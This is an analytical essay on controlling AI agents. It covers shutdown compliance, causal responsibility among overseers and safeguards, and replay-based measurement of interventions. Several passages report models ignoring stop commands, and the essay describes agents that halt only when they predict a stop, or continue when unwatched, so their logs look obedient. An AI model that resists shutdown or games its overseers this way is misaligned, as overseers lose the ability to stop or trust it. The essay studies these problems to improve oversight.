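*The Law of Stop* discusses a result by Benavoli and colleagues, who prove that an ordinary scale of rewards can't express the rule that disobedience is never permissible. If a designer penalises an agent for ignoring a shutdown command, a large enough reward for finishing the task will outweigh the penalty, whatever its size. The designer therefore has to give the command absolute priority over everything else. An agent that merely weighs shutdown against its task could obey 99% of commands and disobey only on the jobs with the most at stake.

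A compliance rate is a poor measure of safety when failures share a cause, because those failures tend to occur together. If failures were independent, an overseer could just repeat the command. Qwen failed to comply with 11.7% of requests on the command-line tasks, so the probability of three independent failures in a row would be only 0.16%. But when Yue sent three stop messages in three minutes, whatever made one fail probably made the others fail too.

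No test can establish that a model is certain to comply. Four of the seven models that Biyani and colleagues tested complied with all 3,000 requests in the developers' sessions. If those tests were independent, they would be good evidence that each model's failure rate in such sessions was below about 0.1%, but not that it was zero. The evidence is weaker because the tests reuse the same 50 sessions. A pass-or-fail standard also can't rank the models that fail it. Carey and Everitt themselves ask when existing methods could achieve "something close enough to ensure safety in practice". What counts as close enough depends on how much harm a single failure could do. A company that backs up every record might reasonably accept a failure rate that would be reckless for an agent that can make irreversible payments.

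Their definition also needs a time limit to handle delay. If the agent in run 3 always halts 300 records late, its obedience is 0 when someone checks immediately after the stop command and 1 when they check at record 700. Carey and Everitt suggest treating a longer run as a series of separate shutdown problems, one at each step. The agent then fails at 300 steps before it passes, which is the same as counting further actions. This handles delay well, but it doesn't show whether any of those 300 steps did lasting damage.

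It is more reasonable to demand certainty from the model and the software that can stop it together than from the model alone. Carey and Everitt's obedience condition requires the system to shut down, whether or not the agent chooses to. Munirathinam's program met that condition every time, even with models that rarely stopped by themselves. An overseer who needs a guarantee should therefore look for it in software that can end the run without the agent's cooperation. How often the model complies, and how much it does before halting, then matter most for the helpers and scripts that the software can't stop.

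## Commands that made no difference, and what counts as a cause

A *redundant command* also changes nothing in a given run, because the same thing would have happened without it. In run 4 of the record job, for example, the agent had already decided to halt at record 400 when the overseer told it to stop there. If control depends on the difference that commands make, this overseer may seem to have had no control.

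The original equations show why that doesn't follow. After a stop, the agent halts at the earlier of two records: $p$, where it would have finished anyway, and $r$, where a stop would halt it. The table gives the result for two agents.

| Agent | Would finish at record 400 anyway | Would finish at record 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys stops at once ($r = 400$) | 400 | 400 |
| Ignores stops ($r = 1{,}000$) | 400 | 1,000 |

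Run 4 belongs in the middle column, where the two agents behave identically. But the obedient agent's overseer can rely on a stop command to keep the agent from passing record 400, whatever it was planning, while the other overseer was lucky in what the agent planned. Whether a command caused something is a fact about one run, but control is a capacity that covers many possible commands and situations. An overseer can therefore have plenty of control in a run where the command caused nothing.

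Even with the obedient agent, the overseer's control in run 4 is incomplete. If the agent would have ignored a command to continue, the overseer could stop it at record 400 but couldn't make it go on to record 401.

After an incident, people usually ask who or what stopped the agent in that run, or why nobody did, and a law like California's, which covers loss of control "causing death", requires an answer. They are looking for an *actual cause*, an event that caused a particular outcome in a particular case. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) contrasts actual causes with general claims such as "smoking causes lung cancer".

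### The but-for test

Under the usual legal test, one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. By this test, the overseer's stop in run 1 caused record 900 to survive, because the agent would otherwise have overwritten it, but did not cause the loss of record 212. In run 4, the stop did not cause any record's outcome by this test, which is also correct.

The but-for test goes wrong when there is a backup. Suppose the company adds an automatic monitor that cuts the agent off when it detects something worrying, and the overseer's stop and the monitor's cut-off take effect at the same instant. Either alone would have halted the agent, so by the but-for test neither caused the halt, and it seems to have had no cause at all. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*.

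On another day, the overseer's stop takes effect a second before the monitor would have acted. This is *preemption*. In the standard example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. Suzy's throw fails the but-for test even though everyone agrees that she broke the bottle. The overseer's stop also fails the test, because the monitor would have acted anyway.

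One response is to describe the outcome more precisely. If the agent overwrites ten records a second, the monitor would have halted it at record 410, so the overseer's stop is a but-for cause of records 401 to 410 surviving. That matters a lot if one of them is an only copy. But the more precise description doesn't explain why the overseer, and not the monitor, halted the agent, or help when both act at the same instant.

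### Halpern's definition

Halpern solves this by comparing the run with one in which the candidate cause is absent but selected other facts stay as they were. Let $\vec{X} = \vec{x}$ be the candidate cause, which may combine several events, and let $\varphi$ be 1 if the outcome happens and 0 if not. In a causal model with background facts $\vec{u}$, the candidate is an actual cause if it meets three conditions.

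1. Both the candidate and the outcome really happened.
2. There is some set of other variables $\vec{W}$, with actual values $\vec{w}$, and some alternative value $\vec{x}'$ for the candidate, such that the outcome would not have happened if $\vec{X}$ had been $\vec{x}'$ while $\vec{W}$ stayed at $\vec{w}$:

$$\varphi_{\vec{x}',\,\vec{w}}(\vec{u}) = 0$$

3. No smaller part of the candidate meets the first two conditions. Otherwise, "dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing" would count as a cause of a fire.

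The left-hand side of the formula is Pearl's counterfactual notation for the value $\varphi$ would have had with those settings. If $\vec{W}$ is empty, the second condition is the but-for test, so a single event that passes that test is always an actual cause. The definition differs from the but-for test only in also letting us hold other parts of the run at their actual values. Halpern's earlier versions, written with Pearl, also let us set those parts to values they never had, which gave some strange results.

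To apply this to the preempted monitor, let $C$ be 1 if the overseer sends the stop and $D$ be 1 if the monitor detects trouble. Let $C_h$ be 1 if the overseer's stop halts the agent, $D_h$ be 1 if the monitor halts it, and $Z$ be 1 if the agent halts.

$$C_h = C, \qquad D_h = D \wedge \neg C_h, \qquad Z = C_h \vee D_h$$

In words, the monitor halts the agent only if it detects trouble and the overseer's stop hasn't already worked. In the actual run, $C$, $D$ and $C_h$ are 1 and $D_h$ is 0. If we keep $D_h$ at 0 and change $C$ to 0, nothing halts the agent, so $Z$ is 0. The overseer's stop is therefore an actual cause. The monitor isn't, because without it the stop still halts the agent, whatever else we hold fixed.

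In this calculation, the overseer is silent and the monitor detects trouble but does nothing. This scenario is odd because a working monitor would have halted the agent. It is acceptable for finding out which process ended the run, but it can't replace the comparison run because it doesn't predict what would have happened without the stop.

When the stop and the monitor act at the same instant, the model is $Z = C \vee D$. Changing only $C$ or only $D$ leaves $Z$ at 1, but changing both makes it 0. The pair is therefore the cause, and the stop is part of it. If the system instead halts only when both the overseer and the monitor signal it to, each signal is a cause by itself.

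In run 4, the agent's own decision ended the run, so the stop command, like the late monitor, was neither a cause nor part of one. This is true whether the agent would have obeyed the command or ignored it.

The verdict on the simultaneous case is less stable than it looks, because it depends on which variables the model contains. Suppose the company's logs have an entry for "monitor acted alone", and someone builds the model around it:

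$$B = D \wedge \neg C, \qquad Z = C \vee B$$

The agent halts in the same circumstances as before. But if we hold $B$ at its actual value of 0 and remove the stop, the agent doesn't halt, so the overseer's stop is now a cause by itself and the monitor isn't part of any cause. A company could therefore give the credit to either its staff or its software by choosing what to log.

Halpern argues that this is a strength, because the choice of variables expresses what we care about. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (Halpern, 2014) had already shown that many disputed examples fit two stories, about which people have different intuitions, and that extra variables can separate them. This is a good reply when the extra variable describes a real difference in how the agent came to halt, but it is less convincing when someone added the variable to get the verdict they wanted.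 Halpern thinks the most anyone can show about a definition is that it is useful, not that it is right.

### Sharing responsibility among safeguards

An event either is an actual cause or isn't, which seems too crude when several safeguards work at once. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a *degree of responsibility*:

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

Here $k$ is the smallest number of other things that would have to change for the outcome to depend on the event. Anything that isn't a cause scores 0. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one voter could decide the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning voters scores 1.

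Suppose the overseer's stop command takes effect at the same instant as one or more automatic safeguards, each of which would have halted the agent on its own.

| Safeguards that act along with the overseer | $k$ | Overseer's degree of responsibility for the halt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| One: a monitor | 1 | 1/2 |
| Two: a monitor and a spending limit | 2 | 1/3 |
| Three: a monitor, a spending limit and an expiring password | 3 | 1/4 |

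The score is a poor measure of how much control the overseer has, because the overseer's stop works equally well in every row. The score falls because the company has added protection. Chockler and Halpern suggest using low scores as a sign that a system can tolerate faults. When the score is 1/4, any three of the four can fail and the agent will still halt.

The scores change if the overseer and all three safeguards do nothing and the agent destroys the only copy of some data. Any one of them could have prevented the loss, so $k$ is 0 and each failure to act has a degree of responsibility of 1, even though credit for the rescue was split four ways. That seems fair, since each safeguard is there in case the others fail.

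Each person's responsibility for a harmful action can still be reduced if the rules make any one person's approval sufficient. If ten managers approve a deletion that needed only one approval, each manager's degree of responsibility is 1/10. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that American tort law often rejects this kind of reduction, citing the principle that a defendant's responsibility doesn't shrink because another wrongdoer also caused the injury.

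Preemption complicates this measure too. When an overseer stops the agent a second before the monitor would have, the overseer scores 1 if we allow a scenario in which the monitor detects trouble and does nothing, and 1/2 if we rule that scenario out as unreasonable. The measure also gives a score of 1 both to someone who decides alone and to each member of a 100–99 majority. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for it.

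### What the overseer believed

The degree of responsibility takes the facts as known, but overseers have to act without knowing all of them. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate *degree of blame*, which is the degree of responsibility that a person should have expected given their beliefs before acting:

$$\text{blame} = \sum_i P(i) \times \text{degree of responsibility in situation } i$$

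$P(i)$ is the probability that the person gave to situation $i$. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one rifle has a live bullet, and none of the marksmen knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

A stop at record 211 of run 1 would have saved record 212, so the overseer's silence was a but-for cause of the loss, and its degree of responsibility is 1. If the overseer thought there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that the next record was an only copy, their degree of blame is 0.001. If a list of only copies was open on their screen, we might instead use the beliefs they should have had, and their blame would be close to 1. Chockler and Halpern allow for both versions and note that legal theories differ on which beliefs matter.

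The formula also applies to credit. Suppose that in run 4 the overseer was sure the agent would obey a stop, and 90% sure it would otherwise carry on. The stop's actual degree of responsibility for the halt is 0, but its expected degree was 0.9. The expected degree is a reasonable way to assess the decision to send the stop, but it isn't evidence of control, because an overseer with a stop button that didn't work could have held the same beliefs.

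Expectations can also matter when the human's involvement would not have helped. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) considers an AI that makes confident decisions alone and passes uncertain ones to a person. If the AI makes a mistake that the person would have made too, the paper calls the outcome inevitable. If the AI never asked, the paper still holds it responsible, along with whoever designed the mechanism for flagging cases, because an AI should allow for the possibility that a human could help. This is a sensible rule for designing systems, but it assigns responsibility for an omission that made no difference.

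### Beckers's account

In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) argues that someone is responsible for an outcome only if they caused it and believed they could have avoided being responsible for it by acting differently.

Beckers builds the causal condition on the older idea that a cause is a necessary member of a set of events that was sufficient for the outcome. When two people each approve a deletion and one approval is enough, each approval is a cause in its own right because it is sufficient by itself. Beckers also requires that there be an alternative action that wouldn't have brought about the outcome by the same route.

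The condition about beliefs compares the action taken, $a$, with some alternative, $a'$. It holds if the person thought that the alternative would make the outcome $O$ less likely:

$$P(O \mid do(a)) > P(O \mid do(a'))$$

It also holds if they thought the outcome was equally likely either way, but the alternative would make them less likely to be a cause of it.

The second possibility deals with an excuse overseers could easily make. Suppose two reviewers are each certain that the other will approve an agent's request to delete a folder. Both approve it, and the folder is deleted. By their own estimates, neither made the deletion more likely, so a rule based only on this probability would excuse them both. Beckers finds that unacceptable. Each reviewer could have refused and left the other to cause the deletion, so both are responsible.

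The probability of the outcome still has to take priority over the probability of being a cause of it, because people can sometimes lower their chance of being a cause by making the outcome more likely. In one of Beckers's examples, a man can turn on a switch connected to a bomb. Turning it on raises the probability of an explosion from 60% to 100%, but lowers the probability that his choice will be a cause of it from 60% to 40%. If his only rule were to avoid causing harm, he would turn it on.

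Beckers raises another objection to Halpern's definition, which bears on oversight. In an example from Rosenberg and Glymour, a gang leader orders the other members to shoot a victim and shoots too. They all obey, although any one bullet would have been enough. Similarly, a junior reviewer might approve whatever a senior reviewer approves, when either approval is sufficient. On Halpern's definition, the senior reviewer's approval is a cause by itself, because without it neither would have approved, and the junior reviewer's approval isn't even part of a cause. On Beckers's definition, the junior reviewer's approval is a cause, which seems better, since the company employed that reviewer to be able to say no.

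Beckers's degree of responsibility also differs from Chockler and Halpern's. Suppose one reviewer approves 90% of requests, the other approves 10%, and each knows the other's habits. Both approve a harmful request, though one approval would have been enough for the harm to occur. The lenient reviewer expected the strict one to refuse, and so believed that approving would raise the probability of harm from 10% to 100%. The strict reviewer believed that approving would raise it only from 90% to 100%. Beckers therefore assigns more responsibility to the lenient reviewer, while Chockler and Halpern's formula gives each of them 1/2.

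Beckers's account assumes control, so it can't be used to determine whether someone has it. Moral responsibility usually also requires control, and Beckers assumes that an AI system meets this condition whenever its program runs correctly. The corresponding assumption for a human overseer would be that they chose freely whether to press the button, which wouldn't establish whether the button works.

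### The overseer who never needs to act

Most overseers spend most of their time not intervening. Frankfurt's cases, such as the learner driver whose instructor could have taken over, are a good way to think about them. In the version Beckers analyses, Jones poisons Smith. Unknown to Jones, Black was watching and would have manipulated him into shooting Smith if Jones hadn't used the poison. Smith would have died whatever Jones decided, but Jones still seems responsible.

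Beckers points out that this is ordinary preemption. Jones's poisoning caused the death, and Black's plan never took effect, so it caused nothing. Halpern's definition and Beckers's own both give this result.

An overseer who silently watches a well-behaved agent is in the same position as Black in Frankfurt's cases, where one person causes what happens and another controls whether anything else can happen. Suppose the overseer of the record job would have stopped the agent as soon as it made a mistake, but it made none. The agent's work caused the good result, which would have been the same without the overseer. Standing by can still be a form of control even when it causes nothing, because the overseer had the power to keep the agent from getting far off course.

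This kind of control is only as good as the overseer's ability to step in. In Frankfurt's example, Black always knows when to intervene and would always succeed. If a real overseer notices 80% of an agent's mistakes and the agent obeys 90% of stop commands, the overseer will halt it after only 72% of mistakes, assuming the two kinds of failure are independent. You can't tell from the record of a successful run whether the overseer could have stepped in, because the record would be the same if the overseer had been asleep.

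Being ready to stop an agent is different from choosing not to stop it. The overseer's readiness made no difference to the flawless run, but each moment of silence did, because an obedient agent would have halted if told to. The silence was a but-for cause of every overwrite that followed. Overseers who could stop an agent and don't are therefore among the causes of what it goes on to do, whether good or bad.

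List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that free choice requires real alternatives, whereas some philosophers take Frankfurt's cases to show that people can act freely without any. Martin Luther supposedly said "I can do no other" when asked to renounce his criticism of the Church, but List thinks he could have renounced it and was unwilling to abandon his values. Applied to oversight, this view suggests that an overseer's silence is a decision to let the agent continue only if the overseer could have stopped it. If the stop button doesn't work, the overseer may be just as content with the agent's work, but the agent's continuing isn't the result of anything they decided.

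A precaution may not have caused a good outcome if the threat never arrived. In an example that Halpern discusses, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, but the assassin has already decided not to poison it. Likewise, an overseer might block an agent's access to the billing database when the agent was never going to touch it. On Halpern's 2015 definition, the block alone didn't cause the database to survive, but the block and the agent's restraint together did. Halpern adds that we can exclude even this joint cause if we ignore scenarios that are less normal than what happened or can't be compared with it in normality. A company shouldn't claim that the block saved the database, but it can truthfully say that the agent had no way to damage the database.

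### Agents that comply in advance

An agent could also make commands redundant by predicting them. Suppose the agent in the record job can see the same warnings as its overseer, and whenever it predicts a stop at record 400, it halts there just before the command arrives. Over 1,000 runs, the logs would show it halting every time the overseer sent a stop and never otherwise. None of the commands would have had any effect, even though the agent would appear perfectly obedient.

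In the causal model, the warning $w$ causes both the overseer's command and the agent's halt. Changing $w$ would change whether the agent halts, but changing only the command would not, because the agent has already acted. The overseer's wishes may still have exactly the influence they should, through the agent's predictions.

Whether this is a problem depends on how the agent would respond to a stop command it had not predicted. One agent may just be quick, and would also obey an unexpected command. Another may ignore commands and stop only when it predicts one, much like Carey and Everitt's chatbot, which gives users what they want without obeying them. To tell the two apart, someone has to send a stop command at a random moment, when nothing in the agent's surroundings suggests that one is coming.

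Complying in advance also has a drawback when both agents obey surprise commands. Suppose that after one warning in five, the overseer would have investigated and let the job continue. An agent that halts as soon as it sees a warning makes that decision for the overseer, who keeps control only if the agent will start again when told to.

The agent's reason for halting early also matters. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose a way to identify such reasons in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Roughly, an agent acts to bring about an outcome if a different action would be just as good for the agent were the outcome guaranteed under that action. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, so if they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them.

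Suppose we guarantee that the remaining records will be safe if the agent continues. If it then has no reason to halt, it was halting to protect the records. Suppose we instead guarantee that the overseer won't send a stop command. If that removes the agent's reason to halt, it was halting to avoid being stopped, perhaps because its training penalised runs that a human interrupted. An agent with this second motive might well carry on when it expects nobody to be watching, even though its logs look the same as those of an agent protecting the records.

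Prediction can also make a safeguard look more useful than it is. In another of Halpern's examples, an assassin poisons the coffee only because the bodyguard has already added the antidote, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. Similarly, an agent might attempt a risky deletion only because it knows that a filter will block it. On Halpern's definition, the filter caused the files to survive, because if we hold the attempted deletion fixed and remove the filter, the files are lost. The but-for test avoids this mistake, because without the filter the agent would not have attempted the deletion and the files would have survived anyway. Halpern's appeal to normality also avoids it, because it would be abnormal for this agent to attempt the deletion without the filter. A company that counts every blocked deletion as a prevented disaster would still overestimate how useful the filter is.

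### How many causes one run can have

These examples suggest that freezing an action is risky when the agent chose it in response to someone else. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) describes a case where appealing to normality doesn't fix the problem. A bodyguard can put an antidote in either the water or the wine. The assassin sees which one and poisons the other. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies.

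Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water, and an assassin who sees this poisons the wine. On Halpern's definition, putting the antidote in the water was a cause of death, because if we hold the assassin's choice of wine fixed, an antidote in the wine would have saved the victim. But the bodyguard had no control over the outcome, since the assassin would have responded to an antidote in the wine by poisoning the water. The same is true of an overseer who protects one of two databases while a hostile agent watches, and then loses the other. Adding normality to Halpern's definition leaves the death with no cause, although the assassin plainly killed the victim.

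Triantafyllou and colleagues propose taking into account what each agent knew. They begin with a minimal set of actions that, if different, would have changed the outcome. An action in that set counts as part of the cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the changed scenario. Otherwise, the changed action is a background condition. In the poisoning case, only the assassin's action counts as a cause under this rule.

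The researchers tested the definitions on a card game in which two programs play as a team against two opponents. In each round, the team that plays the higher total wins a prize. One game had five rounds, so the two programs made ten choices in total, and it ended in a 0–0 draw. The researchers searched for every cause of the programs' failure to win, changing up to four actions at a time.

| Definition | Distinct causes of the draw | Causes, counting each way to reverse the result |
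|---|---|---|
| But-for test | 12 | 19 |
| Halpern | 7 | 13 |
| Triantafyllou and colleagues | 9 | 19 |

Most games with 12 choices had at least 13 causes under Halpern's definition. In most of these games, those causes included at least two actions that belonged in the background by the researchers' standard, and the but-for test misplaced at least three actions.

Correcting such errors changed the two programs' degrees of responsibility by a combined 50% to 112% in the most extreme cases, depending on the scoring method. The total can exceed 100% because it adds the changes for both programs. Typical changes were smaller, but these cases show that two careful investigators could study the same game and disagree about who was mainly responsible just because they used different definitions.

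Causes are harder to identify in real incidents. The researchers knew exactly how each program chose its cards and what part chance had played, and they could search every combination. An investigator rarely knows this much about a language model, and an agent may take hundreds of actions in one run. Halpern proved that even checking whether a single event is a cause is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large causal model. An investigator who names "the cause" has therefore usually picked one of many, and should explain why that one matters. For preventing a repeat, the most useful cause is often one that somebody can change easily, such as a missing backup.

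### From one cause to a capacity

Actual causation can show that an overseer has control even when their commands have little effect on the outcome. Suppose a company's overseer stops an agent 50 times in a year, each time a second before the monitor would have done so. Each stop spares only about ten records compared with a run without it, but the overseer's command was an actual cause of all 50 halts. The command reached the agent and worked, and it would be the company's only way to stop the agent if the monitor failed. A manager who looked only at the number of records spared might miss this and conclude that the overseer is hardly needed.

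The same reasoning can't be used against the monitor. It caused none of the halts, but that would also be true if someone had unplugged it in January, so the halts don't show whether it works. To find out, someone has to let a run continue without the overseer's stop. A company that kept only the safeguards that had caused a halt would remove the monitor even if it worked perfectly, and would then depend entirely on the overseer. The 50 successes also don't establish that the agent would obey a stop in a different kind of job, because each one concerns a single command in a single situation.

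## Whether the effect of an intervention can be measured

Measuring what a command changed requires comparing the actual run with one without the command, which never took place. In some systems, people can produce that second run by *replay*, which means restoring a recorded run to an earlier point and continuing it with a different action. To measure the effect of the stop in run 3 of the record job, someone could restore the database and the agent to their state at record 400, leave out the stop and see how far the agent gets.

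AI agents often continue differently from the same point, so one replay may not be enough to measure an intervention's effect. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models in several set-ups, with ten attempts at each of 500 programming tasks. In one set-up, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time.

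Models normally choose their words partly at random, but the results still varied when the researchers turned that randomness off. Rounding errors and the way servers group requests can change a word. The attempts often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and these small differences grew into different approaches to the task. A fair comparison therefore needs several continuations with the intervention and several without it.

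### What a paired placebo removes

A failed run may succeed on a second try even if nobody corrects anything. *MASIF* (2026) restored failed runs of multi-agent AI systems and let them continue with the original step unchanged. On one set of maths problems, 42.1% of the failed runs then succeeded, and correcting the step gave no clear additional benefit. Counting only the successes after a correction would have suggested a large effect on these problems. Correction did help in four of the study's seven configurations.

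Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, deal with this by using a *paired placebo*. They restore the run to the state before step $t$, replace the agent's action $a_t$ with a correction $a'$, and let the same agent continue five times. Then they do the same with the agent's original action. The effect of the correction is the difference between the two success rates:

$$\hat{\rho}(t, a') = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a') - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a_t)$$

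$Y_j$ is 1 if continuation $j$ succeeds and 0 if it fails. Subtracting the placebo result corrects for the agent's chance of recovering on its own and for any effect of the restart itself.

In one case, an agent was compensating a customer for late deliveries. It issued the refunds but failed the task because its email to the customer was missing something. Two AI models each proposed a different email at step 43. With either correction, 4 of 5 continuations succeeded, compared with 1 of 5 with the original email, so the effect was 60 percentage points.

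A third model changed the refund at step 42 instead. None of the five continuations from this correction succeeded, compared with 3 of 5 with the original refund, an effect of −60 percentage points. The two placebos gave different results although they started only one step apart, probably because restarting at step 42 let the agent rewrite its email. If Canale and Soulis had used the placebo from step 43 for both corrections, the measured effect of the harmful one would have been only −20 points.

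Scores for single cases are rough because each compares only five continuations with the correction and five without. If a correction had no effect and half of the ten continuations succeeded, the successes would still split 4 to 1 or better in its favour about 10% of the time. Averages over many cases are more reliable.

### Explaining a failure and preventing it

Canale and Soulis used this rule to score 13 AI models on how well they diagnosed the failures of agents in a simulated back office. The agents issued refunds, cancelled orders and adjusted stock. To restore a run, the software repeated every recorded action from the start and checked that each observation matched the original byte for byte. The diagnosing model could change one action but couldn't send the agent any advice. A program then compared the final refunds, stock and emails with the correct ones, so the score didn't depend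 on an AI judge.

The researchers selected 62 failures that the agents tended to repeat. When they restarted these runs at random steps with the original action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without this placebo, a model that changed nothing would have seemed to repair more than a quarter of the failures.

Grok 4.7 scored highest, with corrections that raised the success rate by 51.3 points (uncertainty range about 40 to 63). The 13 models' scores were too close to rank the models reliably. Five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model in any continuation.

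Five AI models also acted as live overseers. They watched the same 62 runs along with 25 that were going to succeed, without knowing which were which. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund, the overseer could allow the action or replace it, but could replace only one action per run.

Canale and Soulis tested how well four models could explain failures afterwards and prevent them during a run. GPT-6.1 Sol's corrections raised the success rate by 45.2 points when it saw the whole failed run, but by only 30.6 points when it watched live. It was the only model for which the difference between the two roles was statistically significant.

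GPT-6.1 Sol intervened in all 62 failing runs and only 3 of the 25 successful ones, so it could identify the runs that were in trouble. But it often intervened early, by making the agent read a document or an order. The agent then had to make the important decision itself, and could repeat its mistake. An intervention can therefore come too early to help, as well as after the point of no return.

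These results come from one simulated environment, and a single small model produced two-thirds of the failures. They are therefore stronger evidence that the two skills can differ than that they usually differ.

### Why a failure forecast is not enough

An overseer that reliably spots failing runs can still choose the wrong intervention, and a forecast of failure does not help with that choice. Suppose an agent has an 82% chance of failing in each of two situations. An expert who took over would succeed 90% of the time in situation A but only 10% of the time in situation B. A success is worth 1, a failure −1 and quitting 0, and handing over to the expert subtracts 0.05.

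| Situation | Expected value of continuing | Of handing over | Of quitting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.64 | 0.75 | 0 | Hand over |
| B | −0.64 | −0.85 | 0 | Quit |

A forecast of failure covers only the first column of values. Zhang and colleagues define the advantage of an intervention $i$ in situation $h$ as

$$\tau_i(h) = Q_i(h) - Q_{\text{continue}}(h)$$

where $Q$ is the expected value of each choice. Handing over has an advantage of 1.39 in situation A and −0.21 in situation B, although the risk of failure is the same.

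This is why high risk was a poor guide in their household simulation, where handing over and quitting were each the best choice nearly half of the time. Making the forecast more accurate in the usual sense doesn't help. The researchers adjusted one confidence score so that its probabilities matched the observed failure rates, which cut its average error from 0.463 to 0.006. Decisions based on the score didn't improve, because the adjustment left the situations in the same order of risk, with A and B still mixed together.

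Training the overseer on the results of interventions did help, but the expert in the tests described earlier was idealised and could rescue many runs.

Zhang and colleagues then tried a real expert, GPT-5.4, on 300 new household tasks. These overseers had to decide as the agent worked and could not try out the options first.

| Overseer's method | Tasks handed over | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
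| Predicts failure | 48% | 37% |
| Trained on the results of interventions | 35% | 45% |
| Always hands over | 100% | 40% |

The overseer trained on results completed more tasks with fewer handovers. But the agents used small, older models, and the effects of better handovers and better decisions to quit can't be separated in this test. On a scale where a success counts as 1, this overseer scored only 0.03 higher than it would have by quitting every task immediately.

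The gains were much smaller on two sets of reasoning questions, where the intervention was to have the same model check its answer. This was probably partly because the check rarely helped, so choosing the right moment for it made little difference. On the maths questions, replacing the check with the correct answer raised the gain from 0.028 to 0.127.

Other work on failure forecasts reaches similar conclusions. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) estimates that even perfect forecasts would raise success by only 4 to 8 points in its tests, because interrupting an agent has its own drawbacks. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) recommends judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure, and giving each option the same number of attempts, since a second try improves an agent's chances with or without an alarm.

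### Interventions that harm good runs

Some interventions spoil runs that would have gone well. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested this by adding one steering message at a time to recorded runs. They used four kinds of message, including a critic's review of the work so far and a next action chosen by a stronger model. They tried each kind at every step except the last in each of 1,864 runs and let the agent finish, which produced about 82,000 continuations.

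On tasks in simulated apps, every kind of message tested lowered the average score of runs that had originally succeeded when it was inserted at a random step. The largest average drop, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.14 for an agent based on Gemma and 0.32 for one based on Qwen. Steering every run once, at a step chosen from training data, lowered Qwen's overall success rate by 9.9 points but helped Gemma.

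These drops probably overstate the harm. Runs that already have a perfect score can only stay the same or get worse, and some would have failed on a second try without any message. Li and colleagues did use a placebo, restarting at the same step without a message, when they tested an overseer that learned when to steer. The overseer raised Gemma's success rate on household tasks by 10.7 points, but only 5.0 points remained after they subtracted the placebo's effect.

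In runs that steering could rescue, messages helped most around the middle of the run, but an AI judge usually placed the first error in the last third. Finding the step where a run went wrong therefore doesn't necessarily show when an overseer should have acted.

### How an override's effect spreads

Replay measures the total effect of an intervention, but part of that effect may depend on what people and agents decide afterwards. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) separates that part from the rest in a simulated hospital ward. An AI recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and a simulated clinician can override the AI.

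In one run, the treatment failed after the clinician accepted the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation at step 10. The researchers estimate that the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success if the clinician had overridden the AI and chosen vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Since the treatment failed in the real run, the effect of the missing override is 0.82.

To find how much of this runs through later decisions, they imagine that the clinician and the AI decide everything after step 10 as if the override had happened, while the patient's condition develops as if it hadn't. The treatment then succeeds with a probability of 0.374. The rest of the effect comes from the override's influence on the patient's condition:

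$$\underbrace{0.82}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{0.374}_{\text{later decisions}} + \underbrace{0.446}_{\text{patient's condition}}$$

Later decisions therefore account for 45.6% of the effect and the patient's condition for 54.4%. These shares depend on the order of the calculation, so the researchers could have got a different split if they had changed the patient's condition first and kept the later decisions as they were. They use a delivery game to show that the two effects need not add up to the total when each is measured separately against the original run.

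How the effect is split matters for assigning blame. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that a clinician who did not override the AI might deserve 73.5% of the blame if they could not have predicted the AI's reactions, which account for the other 26.5% of the effect.

How an intervention produces its effect also matters for control, because an effect that depends on the AI's later decisions may disappear when the company installs a new model. A stop command and a cut database connection can have the same total effect, even though the stop command depends more on the agent's cooperation.

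### What data cannot settle about a single run

The figure of 82% depends on the assumption that, roughly, a patient who did relatively well by chance under one treatment would also have done relatively well under the other. This requires ranking the patient's possible conditions, and Triantafyllou and colleagues got similar overall patterns with five other rankings. But that doesn't test the assumption itself, and they acknowledge that such assumptions often fail in practice.

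Some assumption of this kind is hard to avoid. Suppose enough replays establish that a correction raises an agent's success rate from 20% to 80%. If the agent received the correction in one run and succeeded, these rates are not enough to determine whether it would have failed without the correction. The table shows two ways in which 100 runs could produce those rates.

| How the run would end | If the correction never does harm | If every run that would have succeeded without it fails with it |
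|---|---|---|
| Success with or without the correction | 20 | 0 |
| Success only with the correction | 60 | 80 |
| Success only without the correction | 0 | 20 |
| Failure with or without the correction | 20 | 0 |

In both columns, 80 runs succeed with the correction and 20 without it. In the first, 60 of the 80 successes needed the correction, so the chance that this run needed it is 75%. In the second, all 80 did, so the chance is 100%. More replays would make the two success rates more precise but wouldn't show which column is right.

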